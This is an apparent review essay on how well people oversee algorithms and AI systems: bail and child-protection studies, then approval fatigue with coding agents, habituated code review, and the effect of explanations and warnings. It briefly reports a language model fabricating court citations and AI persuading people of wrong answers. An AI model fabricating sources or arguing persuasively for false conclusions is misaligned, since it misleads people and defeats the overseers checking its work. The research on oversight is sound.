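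None of these checks would detect a judge who released parents so that their children had someone at home. *Man and machine* describes a study of other bail judges in which Rambachan assumed less about what judges want. He estimated that at least 20 per cent of them made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. This is a minimum, so it is compatible with 90 per cent, but it gives some idea of how much the 90 per cent figure depends on knowing the judges' aims.

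Because the method holds each judge's release rate fixed, it also can't show whether a judge jails too many people or too few. That question is hard to avoid in sentencing, where judges may legitimately pursue several aims. According to *Man and machine*, Stevenson and Doleac simulated what would have happened in Virginia if judges had always followed an algorithm's advice to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Sentences would have been shorter and reoffending slightly higher, so whether the judges' overrides improved matters depends on how one weighs offenders' freedom against a small increase in crime.

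### Recommendations and blame

The test treats an override as a sign that the judge ranked defendants differently or preferred a different release rate. But the judge may also be thinking about who will take the blame. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) found evidence of this in Kentucky, where judges could already see whether an algorithm rated a defendant's risk as low, moderate or high. In June 2011, the state began recommending that judges not require money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk, without changing how risk was calculated.

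Lenient decisions in those cases rose by about 50 per cent compared with high-risk cases, which got no such recommendation. Some of the rise could have come from judges who had previously ignored the risk rating, because the new policy also required them to consider it. Albright used the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the rating changes but the recommendation doesn't, to estimate that judges had already been using the ratings in about 80 per cent of cases. After allowing for the rest, she attributed a rise of 30 to 40 per cent to the recommendation itself, in cases near the boundary between moderate and high risk.

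Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people accused of minor offences who had no risk factors. Judges hardly need an algorithm to see that these people are low-risk. Albright suggests that judges became more lenient because whoever designed the recommendation would take some of the blame if a released defendant committed a crime. The results fit this explanation, but judges who followed the recommendation to save effort could have produced the same results.

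The Kentucky study shows that an office can change how often its overseers depart from an algorithm without giving them new information about the cases. It measures influence, so it doesn't show whether bail decisions improved.

### A trial with the opposite result

In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly chose the cases in which a judge would see a risk score, the Public Safety Assessment. The judge then decided whether to require cash bail or release the person on a signature. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,891 first-arrest cases from the trial.

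Randomisation gets around part of the problem of unseen outcomes. It makes the cases with and without the score alike, so the same share of people in each group would stay out of trouble if released on a signature. Suppose this share is 75 in 100, and the judge releases 60 of those 75 without the score and 63 with it. Needless cash bail then falls from 15 to 12. In practice nobody knows the share, but it cancels out, so the fall is three whatever the share is, and the 60 and the 63 are in the records.

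The judge agreed with the recommendation about 6 percentage points more often when shown it, but made no fewer mistakes. Ben-Michael and colleagues then estimated how the score would have done by itself. Because the score never decided a case alone in the trial, they could calculate only a range, but even at the best end of that range, the score would have imposed needless cash bail more often than the judge did. For people who went on to commit crimes, they generally found no clear difference between the score and the judge.

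The algorithm beat most judges in one city but lost to a judge in Wisconsin. One reason may be that the Wisconsin trial involved a single judge, as a later study of child protection points out, and this judge could resemble the best 10 per cent in the other city. Angelova and colleagues also set the algorithm's release rate to match the judge's, while Ben-Michael and colleagues took the recommendations as they stood, which were harsher than the judge's decisions. A more lenient cut-off on the same score might have matched or beaten the judge. The Wisconsin figures are also interim, covering about 40 per cent of the trial's cases.

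### Child protection

In American child protection, workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied a hotline where an algorithm sometimes displayed the wrong risk score. In another paper, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova trace the errors to a glitch in how the tool was set up. Because of the glitch, researchers can tell which scores were wrong without having to find out what happened to the child.

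Workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where an override needed a supervisor's approval. So they could tell good scores from bad ones to some extent, which is more than most of the bail judges managed. But a glitch may be easier to catch than an ordinary mistake. A worker who knows a family's history can see that a score doesn't fit it, but that knowledge helps less when the score fits the history and the family is an exception.

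In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025; figures from the February 2026 version) ran a randomised trial with 4,681 reports to a child protection agency. Teams of about five workers discussed each report and decided whether to send an investigator. For a random set of families, the teams could also consult a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would enter foster care.

Hospital admissions for injuries were 21 per cent lower among children whose teams had access to the score. Hospitals record injuries whether or not anyone investigated the family, so this measure avoids the gap in the bail data. The teams seem to have used the score as a summary of the family's past, which left more time to discuss what had changed. Their notes referred more to things the score did not cover, such as family structure. They didn't carry out more investigations overall or investigate high-scoring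 children more often.

This is good evidence that people with the algorithm did better than people without it. The evidence that they also did better than the algorithm would have done alone is weaker, because no families in the trial had their cases decided by the score alone, so Grimon and Mills had to estimate that comparison. The claim is plausible, though, because the score predicts how much danger a child is in, while the team has to judge whether a visit would help.

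### Parole and hiring

Parole officers face a similar problem, since the supervision they choose may affect whether someone reoffends. In Georgia, an algorithm recommended one of three levels of supervision, and officers could choose another. In *Striking a Balance*, Assamidanov and Powell (2023) examined 8,352 cases close to the boundaries between levels. The three-year rearrest rate was 5 to 8 percentage points lower when officers chose stricter supervision than the algorithm recommended, but not clearly different when they chose lighter supervision.

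Assamidanov and Powell see this as a sign that officers know whom to watch more closely. But if strict supervision reduces crime for everyone, officers could have got the same result by picking people at random. They may also have picked people who were less likely to be rearrested anyway. Assamidanov and Powell think the people picked were more likely to be rearrested, because officers were stricter with people who had violent records. But those people were also slightly older than the ones for whom officers followed the algorithm, and had fewer past arrests for felonies and drugs. These differences usually go with less reoffending.

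In the best-known study of hiring, however, Hoffman, Kahn and Li found in 2018 that managers who often overrode a hiring tool's recommendations hired worse employees, according to Angelova and colleagues' summary. But how often the bail judges overrode recommendations was unrelated to the quality of their overrides. One weakness of comparing managers is that those who struggle to attract good applicants may have to override the tool more often. Another is that, as with bail, nobody sees how the rejected applicants would have done.

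### Giving some overseers the power to override and not others

A company can avoid most of these difficulties by deciding at random who may override. In *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms*, Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026) did this with 553 workers who restocked vending machines for a large Chinese retailer. An AI system decided how much of each product to load. Some workers had to follow it, some could override it freely, and some could reduce the amount for at most two products per machine.

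| Rule | Stock, compared with no overrides | Sales, compared with no overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Free overrides | −1.95% | −1.19% |
| At most two reductions per machine | −1.28% | No harm found |

Workers who could override the system without limit removed some products that would have sold. When limited to two overrides, workers kept about two-thirds of the reduction in stock without losing sales, because they chose better products to override. They evidently had information that the system lacked, but also acted on weaker hunches when there was no limit. The limit worked best with experienced workers.

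A court could hardly adopt the same rule, because the third defendant has as much right to a judge's attention as the first two. An employer could still learn from it that some overrides may be very good even if the average one is not. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes another field experiment, in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when the researchers encouraged them to evaluate an AI's recommendations critically.

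Removing human discretion altogether can also do harm. *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) reports an experiment at Peru's environmental enforcement agency that compared case lists managers drew up for their analysts with lists from an algorithm. The share of cases analysts completed on time was 5 percentage points lower when the algorithm chose the cases.

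### Why the algorithms are so simple

Most of the algorithms in the court and child-protection studies are short formulas. The Public Safety Assessment adds up points for age and a few facts about a person's criminal history. The bail algorithm in the mid-Atlantic city also adds up points, then converts the total to a score from 1 to 6. Judges could redo the sum themselves. The developers of the child-protection tool considered more complex methods but chose a form of logistic regression because it ran faster.

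Field studies also lag behind the technology because outcomes take years to observe. Assamidanov and Powell had to follow people for three years after their release from prison, and their data begin in 2013.

A more sophisticated formula might not have changed much. When Angelova and colleagues tried a modern machine-learning method on the same facts, the misconduct rate fell by a further 0.4 points on average, and the share of judges who did worse rose from 90 to 95 per cent. Ben-Michael and colleagues gave the Wisconsin score's inputs to Llama 3, a language model that is now old, and it too recommended needless cash bail more often than the judge imposed it. Because these tests used only a handful of facts, they provide little evidence about how a system would perform if it could read the whole file, including the officer's concerns and the details of the charge.

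Such a system would leave an overseer less to add, so the better judges' advantage might shrink or disappear. She would also find it harder to know when she had something to add. Grimon and Mills think their child-protection teams did well partly because they knew what went into the score and could concentrate on what it left out.

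## Overseeing language models and agents whose work is hard to check

A judge can recompute a bail score in a minute. To check a legal argument drafted by a language model (a system trained on large amounts of text to write and answer questions), she has to read it, look up its sources and decide whether the reasoning is sound. Some language models also work as agents, which carry out a task in many steps on their own. An agent that writes software may run hundreds of commands in an afternoon, and its overseer has to decide which to look at.

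An overseer accepts or rejects a risk score as a whole, but she can also edit a written draft, which may be right in nine paragraphs and wrong in the tenth. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that readers tend to take polished writing as a sign of reliability, although language models often write just as confidently when they are wrong. In one case the paper cites, lawyers filed a court brief containing six citations that a language model had made up.

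The lawyers could have looked up the six cases fairly quickly. Checking whether a real case supports an argument takes longer, and checking new reasoning can take as long as redoing the work. An overseer who knows less about the subject than the AI may not recognise a mistake even when she reads it closely.

### When to check

An overseer with a full day's work can't check everything. A simple rule is to check when

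p × L × d > k,

where p is the chance that the work contains an error, L is the cost of an error she misses, d is the chance that checking finds it, and k is the cost of checking.

Suppose that a language model drafts support plans for an employment adviser, and that checking a plan takes €10 worth of her time.

| Plan | Chance of error | Cost of a missed error | Chance that checking finds it | Average saving from checking | Worth €10? |
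|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary plan | 5% | €400 | 80% | €16 | Yes |
| Same plan from a more accurate model | 2% | €400 | 80% | €6.40 | No |
| Plan with errors that are hard to spot | 5% | €400 | 40% | €8 | No |
| Plan that could end someone's benefits | 2% | €4,000 | 40% | €32 | Yes |

By this rule, an adviser is right to check less as the model improves, unless she also gives it more important work. The third plan is more worrying. She is right not to check it, but only because she is bad at finding its errors. One plan in 20 still goes out with an error.

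She also has to know p, and if she stops checking she won't notice when it rises. So it makes sense to check some plans at random even when the rule is not to check. If she finds no errors in 60 random plans, the true error rate could still be as high as 5 per cent (the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence interval). She would need about 300 clean plans to lower that limit to 1 per cent, even if she never missed an error.

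Overseers may neglect other things while using an AI's drafts, which can offset the benefits. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment at the Chinese retailer Alibaba, which gave randomly chosen customer-service staff an AI assistant that drafted diagnoses and solutions. Staff could use, edit or ignore the drafts. On average, staff with the assistant worked faster and got better ratings, though their customers were just as likely to return with the same problem within three days. Weaker staff gained most. Among the fifth of staff with the best previous ratings, however, ratings fell and more customers came back. These staff were handling several chats at once, and when they used the assistant in a chat, they spent longer away from that chat. Ni and colleagues think the assistant disrupted a routine that had worked well.

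### Following a chatbot's answers

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) uses the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. Shaw and Nave studied it with seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

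In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult ChatGPT beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions made the chatbot randomly give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. People consulted it on a little over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7 per cent of its right answers and 79.8 per cent of its wrong ones.

| | Puzzles answered correctly |
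|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot set to give the right answer | 71.0% |
| Chatbot set to give the wrong answer | 31.5% |

The 79.8 per cent figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because many of these people would probably have answered wrongly anyway. The table is a better guide, although it includes puzzles on which people never opened the chat. A chatbot set to be wrong lowered accuracy by 14 points overall. If it affected only the people who consulted it, their accuracy fell by about 27 points, from perhaps 46 per cent to 19 per cent, so they lost about six in ten of the answers they would have got right alone.

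A trial with 13 Spanish family doctors measured how often a doctor and an AI make the same mistake by coincidence. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, an AI assistant produced suggestions in all 260 consultations but showed them to the doctor in only some. When its main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it 55.8 per cent of the time if the doctor could see it, and 38.8 per cent if not. So most of the matches would probably have happened without the AI, and the difference between the two rates could be due to chance. Doctors with the assistant were more likely to include the correct diagnosis among their top three (74.6 per cent against 62.3).

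Shaw and Nave's participants were right about 51 per cent of the time with the chatbot, slightly more often than without it, even though the chatbot was wrong half the time. But their confidence rose more than their accuracy, averaging 77 out of 100, compared with 65 for people working alone.

#### Did they have a good reason to check?

Participants had no reason to suspect that someone had tampered with the chatbot, and the first experiment gave them no bonus for accuracy. By the rule above, people with nothing at stake don't need to check. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be sensible. They infer a lack of scrutiny from participants' answers, but someone who thought hard about a wrong explanation and was convinced by it would have given the same answers.

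In their third experiment, some of the 450 online participants had more at stake. They earned 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they were right.

| | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% |
| Bonus and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% |

People who got the bonus and feedback were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones, with a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.2 compared with 0.3 for the others. The feedback also showed them that this chatbot often made mistakes, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of learning about the chatbot.

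Participants still followed more than half of the chatbot's wrong answers. They got 63.3 per cent of puzzles right with the chatbot available, about the same as the 64.2 per cent they got on a puzzle without it. In another of the experiments, a 30-second time limit made people less accurate but did not detectably change how well they told right answers from wrong ones.

### Why being convinced is weak evidence

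An overseer who reads the AI's explanation carefully may still end up believing something false. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the second *International AI Safety Report* that, in experiments, AI-generated content can influence people as effectively as human-written content. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI persuaded people better than debate champions did and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Debaters often have to argue whichever side they are assigned, so an AI that can beat them can presumably make a good case for a wrong answer too.

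An overseer learns more from being convinced by an AI if it would rarely have convinced her when it was wrong. Suppose she starts out 80 per cent sure that the AI is right (odds of 4 to 1), and its explanations convince her 90 per cent of the time when it is right.

| How often wrong explanations convince her | Chance the AI is right if she is convinced | Chance the AI is right if she is not |
|---|---|---|
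| 30% | 92% | 36% |
| 80% | 82% | 67% |

With the more persuasive AI, in the second row, being convinced adds only two points to her original 80 per cent. Any doubt she still has is stronger evidence than being convinced, but weaker than it was with the less persuasive AI. She would learn more from a check that doesn't depend on the AI's eloquence, such as looking up a source or running the program.

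### Approving an agent's requests

The AI company Anthropic makes Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software on a user's computer. For most of its history, Claude Code has asked for permission by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", where people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

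Users approve 97 per cent of permission requests but reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents for approval, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This suggests that people check more carefully when there is more to decide, although they may also reject a plan because it made them realise they wanted something else.

Many people stop answering an agent's individual approval requests as they gain experience. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that, in a study Anthropic published in February 2026, users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically about 20 per cent of the time, while users with 750 sessions did so over 40 per cent of the time. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for beginners, according to the wiki jc-aiwiki.

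Experienced users may be watching for trouble instead of approving each step, but the figures don't prove that they are more vigilant. A user who receives permission requests can stop the agent by refusing one, but a user who has turned them off can only interrupt it. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes a "steady accumulation of trust" but adds that some users may simply have been changing the default settings to suit themselves. People who found the agent unreliable also probably gave up long before their 750th session.

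#### What 97 per cent means

If one command in 100 should be refused, a perfect overseer would approve 99 per cent. Someone who approves 97 per cent is refusing too many, and may still be approving the bad one. Like any rate of agreement, the 97 per cent approval rate can't show whether users trust the agent blindly or the agent is reliable.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. Auto mode, an automated check that can replace permission requests, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. Testers refused only six commands that auto mode would have allowed, so using both would have blocked 943.

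This is good evidence that the testers were not reading carefully, but real users may do better because they are working on their own projects and have more to lose. The testers refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests, which looks like fatigue. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in auto mode, and its article does not report how often auto mode blocked safe commands.

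The rule for checking helps explain why people approve requests without reading them. Suppose one command in 10,000 would do $10,000 of damage, and reading a request takes five seconds of a developer's time, worth about 14 cents. If she catches 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands, reading prevents about 14 cents of damage per request on average, roughly what her time is worth. If she catches 5 per cent, it prevents only 5 cents of damage, which is less than her time is worth. An automated check that catches 89 per cent prevents 89 cents of damage. In August 2026 Anthropic began making auto mode the default, though it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to working systems themselves.

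#### Reviewing finished code

People also review an agent's work after the agent has finished. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. Reviewers approved 27.9 per cent of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4 per cent in the last tenth. Over the same span, they wrote 22 per cent fewer comments on the code per review. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient with everyone.

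Yu and colleagues consider three explanations: reviewers had learned that the code deserved more trust, they were giving in to a growing backlog, or they were approving out of habit. They favour habit, arguing that reviewers whose trust was justified would have approved more without inspecting less. That argument is weak, because a reviewer who finds fewer problems has fewer comments to write, and one with good reason to expect fewer errors should check less. Yu and colleagues accept that they had no direct measure of whether the code improved. Bugs found after approval would be better evidence.

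The change is also hard to see in reviewers' comments. A follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), suggests that simple measures of wording may miss it because the comments are short (a median of 11 words) and the rise in approvals is small (d = 0.25).

### Rejecting work that is right

Overseers can also perform much worse when they reject an AI's correct work. In Goh and colleagues' 2024 trial of 50 physicians, GPT-4 barely improved physicians' performance, although the model scored higher on its own.

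By 2026, when an AI's answer differed from the answer key, the mistake could be in the key. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from specialists in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. The best agent, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved 49 of them correctly, at an average cost of under $3 per problem.

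Chandra and colleagues had at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong. When they consulted the specialists, they learned that the specialists' own solutions contained subtle errors and that Astra's answer was correct in each case.

Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, found the same problem on a larger scale. They asked physicists to examine 308 apparent errors by AI on six widely used physics tests. Only 19 were the AI's fault. In 194 cases the question or the reference answer was faulty, and in 95 the grader had rejected a correct answer. One grading program gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the reference answer was √6P/18, which is the same quantity.

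Both teams checked most closely the answers that disagreed with the answer key. A check prompted by disagreement would miss any mistake that an expert and an AI both made. The results are therefore better evidence about what to do when an expert and an AI disagree than about how often the AI is right.

Suppose a physicist gets 90 per cent of such problems right and her errors are independent of the AI's. If she disagrees with Astra, which got 98 per cent right, the odds are about 5 to 1 that Astra is right, provided one of them is. If she disagrees with GLM 5.3, which got 42 per cent right under the same conditions, the odds are about 12 to 1 in her favour. She needs to know which model she is checking, since both can produce a confident-sounding derivation. She can also compare the two derivations and find the first step where they differ, which is usually quicker than solving the problem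 again.

An overseer who may wrongly "correct" good work has to count that as a cost of checking. Let f be the chance that she spoils a piece of work that was right, and M the cost of doing so. She should then check only when

p × L × d − (1 − p) × f × M > k.

For the employment adviser's ordinary plan, checking saved €16 on average and cost €10. If she also spoils 5 per cent of the good plans she checks, at a cost of €200 each, she loses €9.50 of that saving. The remaining €6.50 is less than the €10 her time costs, so she would do better not to check the plan.

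## What shifts an overseer's trust, and whether it helps

Employers and designers try to change how overseers use an AI's advice by adding explanations or warnings, making overseers decide before they see the advice, or letting them adjust it. Ideally, overseers would then accept more right advice and less wrong advice. Many of these measures only make them accept more advice, or less, whether or not it is right.

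Suppose an overseer who disagrees with an AI accepts its advice 75 per cent of the time when it is right and 50 per cent when it is wrong. A new screen design raises those figures to 85 and 64 per cent. Her sensitivity (d′) is still about 0.7, so she is no better at telling good advice from bad and has only lowered her threshold for accepting it. With the new design, she will make fewer mistakes if the AI is right in more than about 58 per cent of their disagreements, and more if it is right less often.

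### Explanations

Several early studies found that people made better decisions when an AI explained its answers. Bansal, Wu and colleagues pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) that the AI in those studies was much more accurate than the people, so anything that persuaded people to accept more of its advice would have improved their decisions.

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks that people and the AI did about equally well. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from the US law school admission test. Some participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which was a set of highlighted phrases for the reviews and a short written argument for the logic questions.

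On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI 84 per cent. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence scored 89 per cent, and those who also saw an explanation scored 88 per cent. In general, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. The book reviews were a partial exception, because explaining the AI's answer improved accuracy by about 5 per cent when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot those mistakes themselves, and may have learned from them to rely on the AI less.

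#### When an explanation makes checking cheap

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, asked 731 people to find the exits of mazes with help from a simulated AI. Explanations did not change how often people followed the AI's wrong answers on easy mazes, but they reduced it on harder ones. People also followed fewer wrong answers when the explanations were easier to understand or when a correct answer earned more money.

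A large maze may take minutes to solve, but checking whether a proposed route runs through a wall takes only seconds. The logic questions in the earlier experiment were not so much easier to check than to solve. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that explanations rarely helped in past studies because reading and checking one took about as much effort as doing the task. The two sets of results are therefore compatible, since an explanation helps people reject wrong answers if it makes checking much easier than it would be without one.

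Under the rule for when to check, an explanation is useful if it makes checking easier or more likely to find an error. Suppose an AI drafts a support plan for a job seeker and quotes the line in his file that each recommendation is based on. An employment adviser can quickly look up the lines and see whether they support the plan. If the AI only makes the plan sound reasonable, the adviser may underestimate the chance of an error and stop checking when she shouldn't.

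*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) argues that explanations are useful only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer, and that for most tasks no kind of explanation makes this easy. For example, a prediction that a job seeker will still be out of work in a year is hard to verify because an adviser can check the facts behind it, but not whether they will lead to that result. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more when an AI's output is harder to verify.

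#### Three ways to present a diagnosis

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases from a short description and one or more scans. One group worked without AI. The others saw output from GPT-4, now an old model, in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

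| What radiologists saw | GPT-4's own accuracy | Gave GPT-4's diagnosis when it was right | Gave GPT-4's diagnosis when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Ranked list (first choice) | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

(The ranges depend on whether the explanation was itself correct. With step-by-step reasoning, no wrong diagnosis had a correct explanation.)

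Radiologists who saw GPT-4's reasoning were the most accurate. Their accuracy was 12.2 percentage points higher than that of radiologists without AI (95 per cent confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2) and 7.2 points higher than that of radiologists who saw the diagnosis alone (0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists notice GPT-4's mistakes.

The table supports this conclusion only when the reasoning is compared with the ranked list. Radiologists who saw the diagnosis alone were just as unlikely to repeat GPT-4's mistakes as those who saw the reasoning. The group with step-by-step reasoning also had better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 16 of their cases, compared with 15 for the diagnosis alone and 13 for the first choice on the list. The advantage of reasoning remained after a statistical adjustment for this, but disappeared when the researchers kept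 only the cases on which GPT-4 was right in all three formats or wrong in all three. On those cases, accuracy was 94 per cent with reasoning, 96 with the list and 90 with the diagnosis alone, and chance could explain the differences. Reasoning may still have a real benefit, because this test leaves out many cases and each group had only 23 to 30 radiologists.

Doctors are familiar with ranked lists, yet the radiologists who saw one repeated most of GPT-4's wrong first choices. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of other possibilities. However, the cases GPT-4 got wrong differed between groups, and some may have misled doctors with or without a list.

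#### Feeling that one understands

An explanation can also make people feel that they understand a system without helping them judge its answers. In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026), 200 people judged whether each of 12 used cars was worth more or less than $15,000. They answered, saw an AI's answer and could then change their own. About half also saw how much each feature of the car had contributed to the AI's answer. The researchers had altered some of the AI's inputs so that its answers were right only half the time.

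On average, each participant changed 0.6 wrong answers to right ones and 1.0 right answers to wrong ones. People who could not tell good advice from bad would produce the same ratio if about 62 per cent of their first answers were right, because they would have more right answers than wrong ones to change.

People who found the AI more transparent switched more often to both right and wrong answers, and the associations were almost equally strong (0.174 and 0.173). Matschak and colleagues emphasise the switches to wrong answers. In their model, people who see an AI as transparent also see it as more competent and more responsible for the result, so they follow more of its wrong advice. But participants gave these ratings after the task, so those who had followed the AI may have rated it highly to justify that choice. The researchers randomised only whether people saw explanations, and seeing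 them had little direct correlation with either kind of switch (0.04 for right answers and 0.11 for wrong ones).

#### Tutors who overrode good advice

In Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), *AI Knows Best?*, 47 trained tutors and 48 other people recruited online judged whether tutors had praised students effectively, for instance by praising effort instead of talent. GPT-4's verdicts, which sometimes came with written reasons, were right on 16 of every 20 items. The rows without AI show how people did on the same kinds of items when they couldn't see these verdicts.

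| | Errors where the AI was right | Errors where the AI was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutors, no AI | 25.1% | 51.6% | 69.6% |
| Tutors, verdict only | 20.6% | 66.0% | 70.3% |
| Tutors, verdict and reasons | 15.6% | 75.0% | 72.6% |
| Others, no AI | 22.3% | 53.6% | 71.4% |
| Others, verdict only | 13.4% | 75.5% | 74.2% |
| Others, verdict and reasons | 11.5% | 79.7% | 74.8% |

Written reasons made both groups accept more right verdicts and more wrong ones. The reasons did not significantly improve accuracy, and tutors took about 10 seconds per item with them, compared with 6 when they saw only the verdict. Highlighting the relevant words had no clear effect on how often people accepted wrong verdicts or rejected right ones.

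The tutors rejected more correct verdicts than the other participants did, although they were no more accurate on their own. They were also no better at telling right verdicts from wrong ones, with a rough d′ of about 0.4 for both groups, calculated from the verdict-only rows. Anyone who copied GPT-4 every time would have scored 80 per cent. These tutors were aged 18 to 29, so the result may not apply to teachers with decades of experience.

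### Warnings

A warning is easier to add than an explanation. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments that tested warnings. Participants judged whether pictures of invented tissue samples had more dark or light cells. An AI's suggestion appeared with each of 60 samples. It was right on 50 and wrong on the ten with one particular mixture of cells, such as 40 per cent dark and 60 per cent light. The samples with the reverse mixture are a useful comparison because they were about equally mixed and the AI was right on them.

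| Experiment | What participants were told or given | Errors where the AI was wrong | Errors on the reverse mixture, where the AI was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 students) | Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 5% |
| 1 | AI is 80% correct | 20% | 6% |
| 1 | AI is 20% wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 2 (198 people online) | No warning | 30% | 6% |
| 2 | AI can be biased and make mistakes | 17% | 6% |
| 3 (243 people online) | No warning | 35% | 3% |
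| 3 | Same warning as in experiment 2 | 32% | 5% |
| 3 | Warning, but no AI | 4% | 13% |

In the first two experiments, people who read about the AI's errors followed less of its wrong advice and still accepted nearly all of its right advice. So the warnings seem to have helped them tell the two apart. In the third experiment, which repeated the second with an extra group, the same warning made little difference while the AI was on.

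Vicente and Matute recommend telling users how often an AI is wrong instead of how often it is right. But the results for the groups given these two messages, 13 and 20 per cent, could differ by chance. In the first experiment, only the group told "20% wrong" and the group given no information clearly differed, and only in the second half of the AI-assisted samples.

People then classified 25 more samples without the AI. In the third experiment, those who had used the AI without a warning still misclassified 24 per cent of the samples the AI had got wrong, compared with 15 per cent for people who had seen the warning and 6 per cent for people who had never used the AI. The warning may have reduced how much of the AI's mistake people learned, although the two groups that used the AI did not differ significantly.

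Participants in the first experiment who received no information about the AI's accuracy later estimated that 22 per cent of its suggestions had been wrong, close to the true 17 per cent. They still followed many of the wrong ones, so a roughly accurate sense of how often the AI erred did not enable them to identify which suggestions to doubt.

People could usually see the answer in these samples if they looked, so a warning only had to get them to look carefully. When work is hard to check, an overseer who reads a warning may be unable to find the errors, and can only become more suspicious of everything. Vicente and Matute also cite an experiment by Vered and colleagues in which people followed an AI's wrong advice despite a warning about its limitations.

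### Confidence signals

Unlike a warning, which applies equally to every case, a confidence signal shows the overseer which cases deserve doubt. Suppose an AI is right 80 per cent of the time and an overseer 75 per cent. With no other information, she does best to follow the AI every time. Now suppose the AI marks half of its answers as confident and is right on 95 per cent of those and 65 per cent of the rest. If her own accuracy is 75 per cent in both halves, she gets 85 per cent right overall by following the confident answers and deciding the other cases herself. In selective automation, the same signal determines which cases she is given.

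The signal has to be accurate, but language models often sound certain when they are wrong. One solution is to ask other models to rate the answer's accuracy. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians six written cases with ChatGPT-5.1 recommendations they could consult. The researchers had put serious errors into the recommendations for three cases. Half the physicians saw only the recommendations. The other half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating with a traffic light. The rating averaged the scores given by three language models from different families.

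Physicians with these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). That figure combines flawed and sound cases. The signals could have raised scores by 15 points on the flawed cases and left the others unchanged, or raised them by 20 points on the flawed cases and lowered them by 5 on the sound ones because some physicians became too suspicious. The difference matters to an employer whose AI makes few mistakes, because nearly all of its cases would be sound.

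The physicians received both signals together, so the trial can't separate their effects. The benchmark figure was the same for every case, so it could only make them more or less willing to accept advice in general, while the traffic light could help them identify a particular mistake. But the researchers had inserted the mistakes, and other models may catch these more easily than ChatGPT's own errors. Models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes as ChatGPT. A trial using ChatGPT's own errors would better test how the traffic light would work in a hospital.

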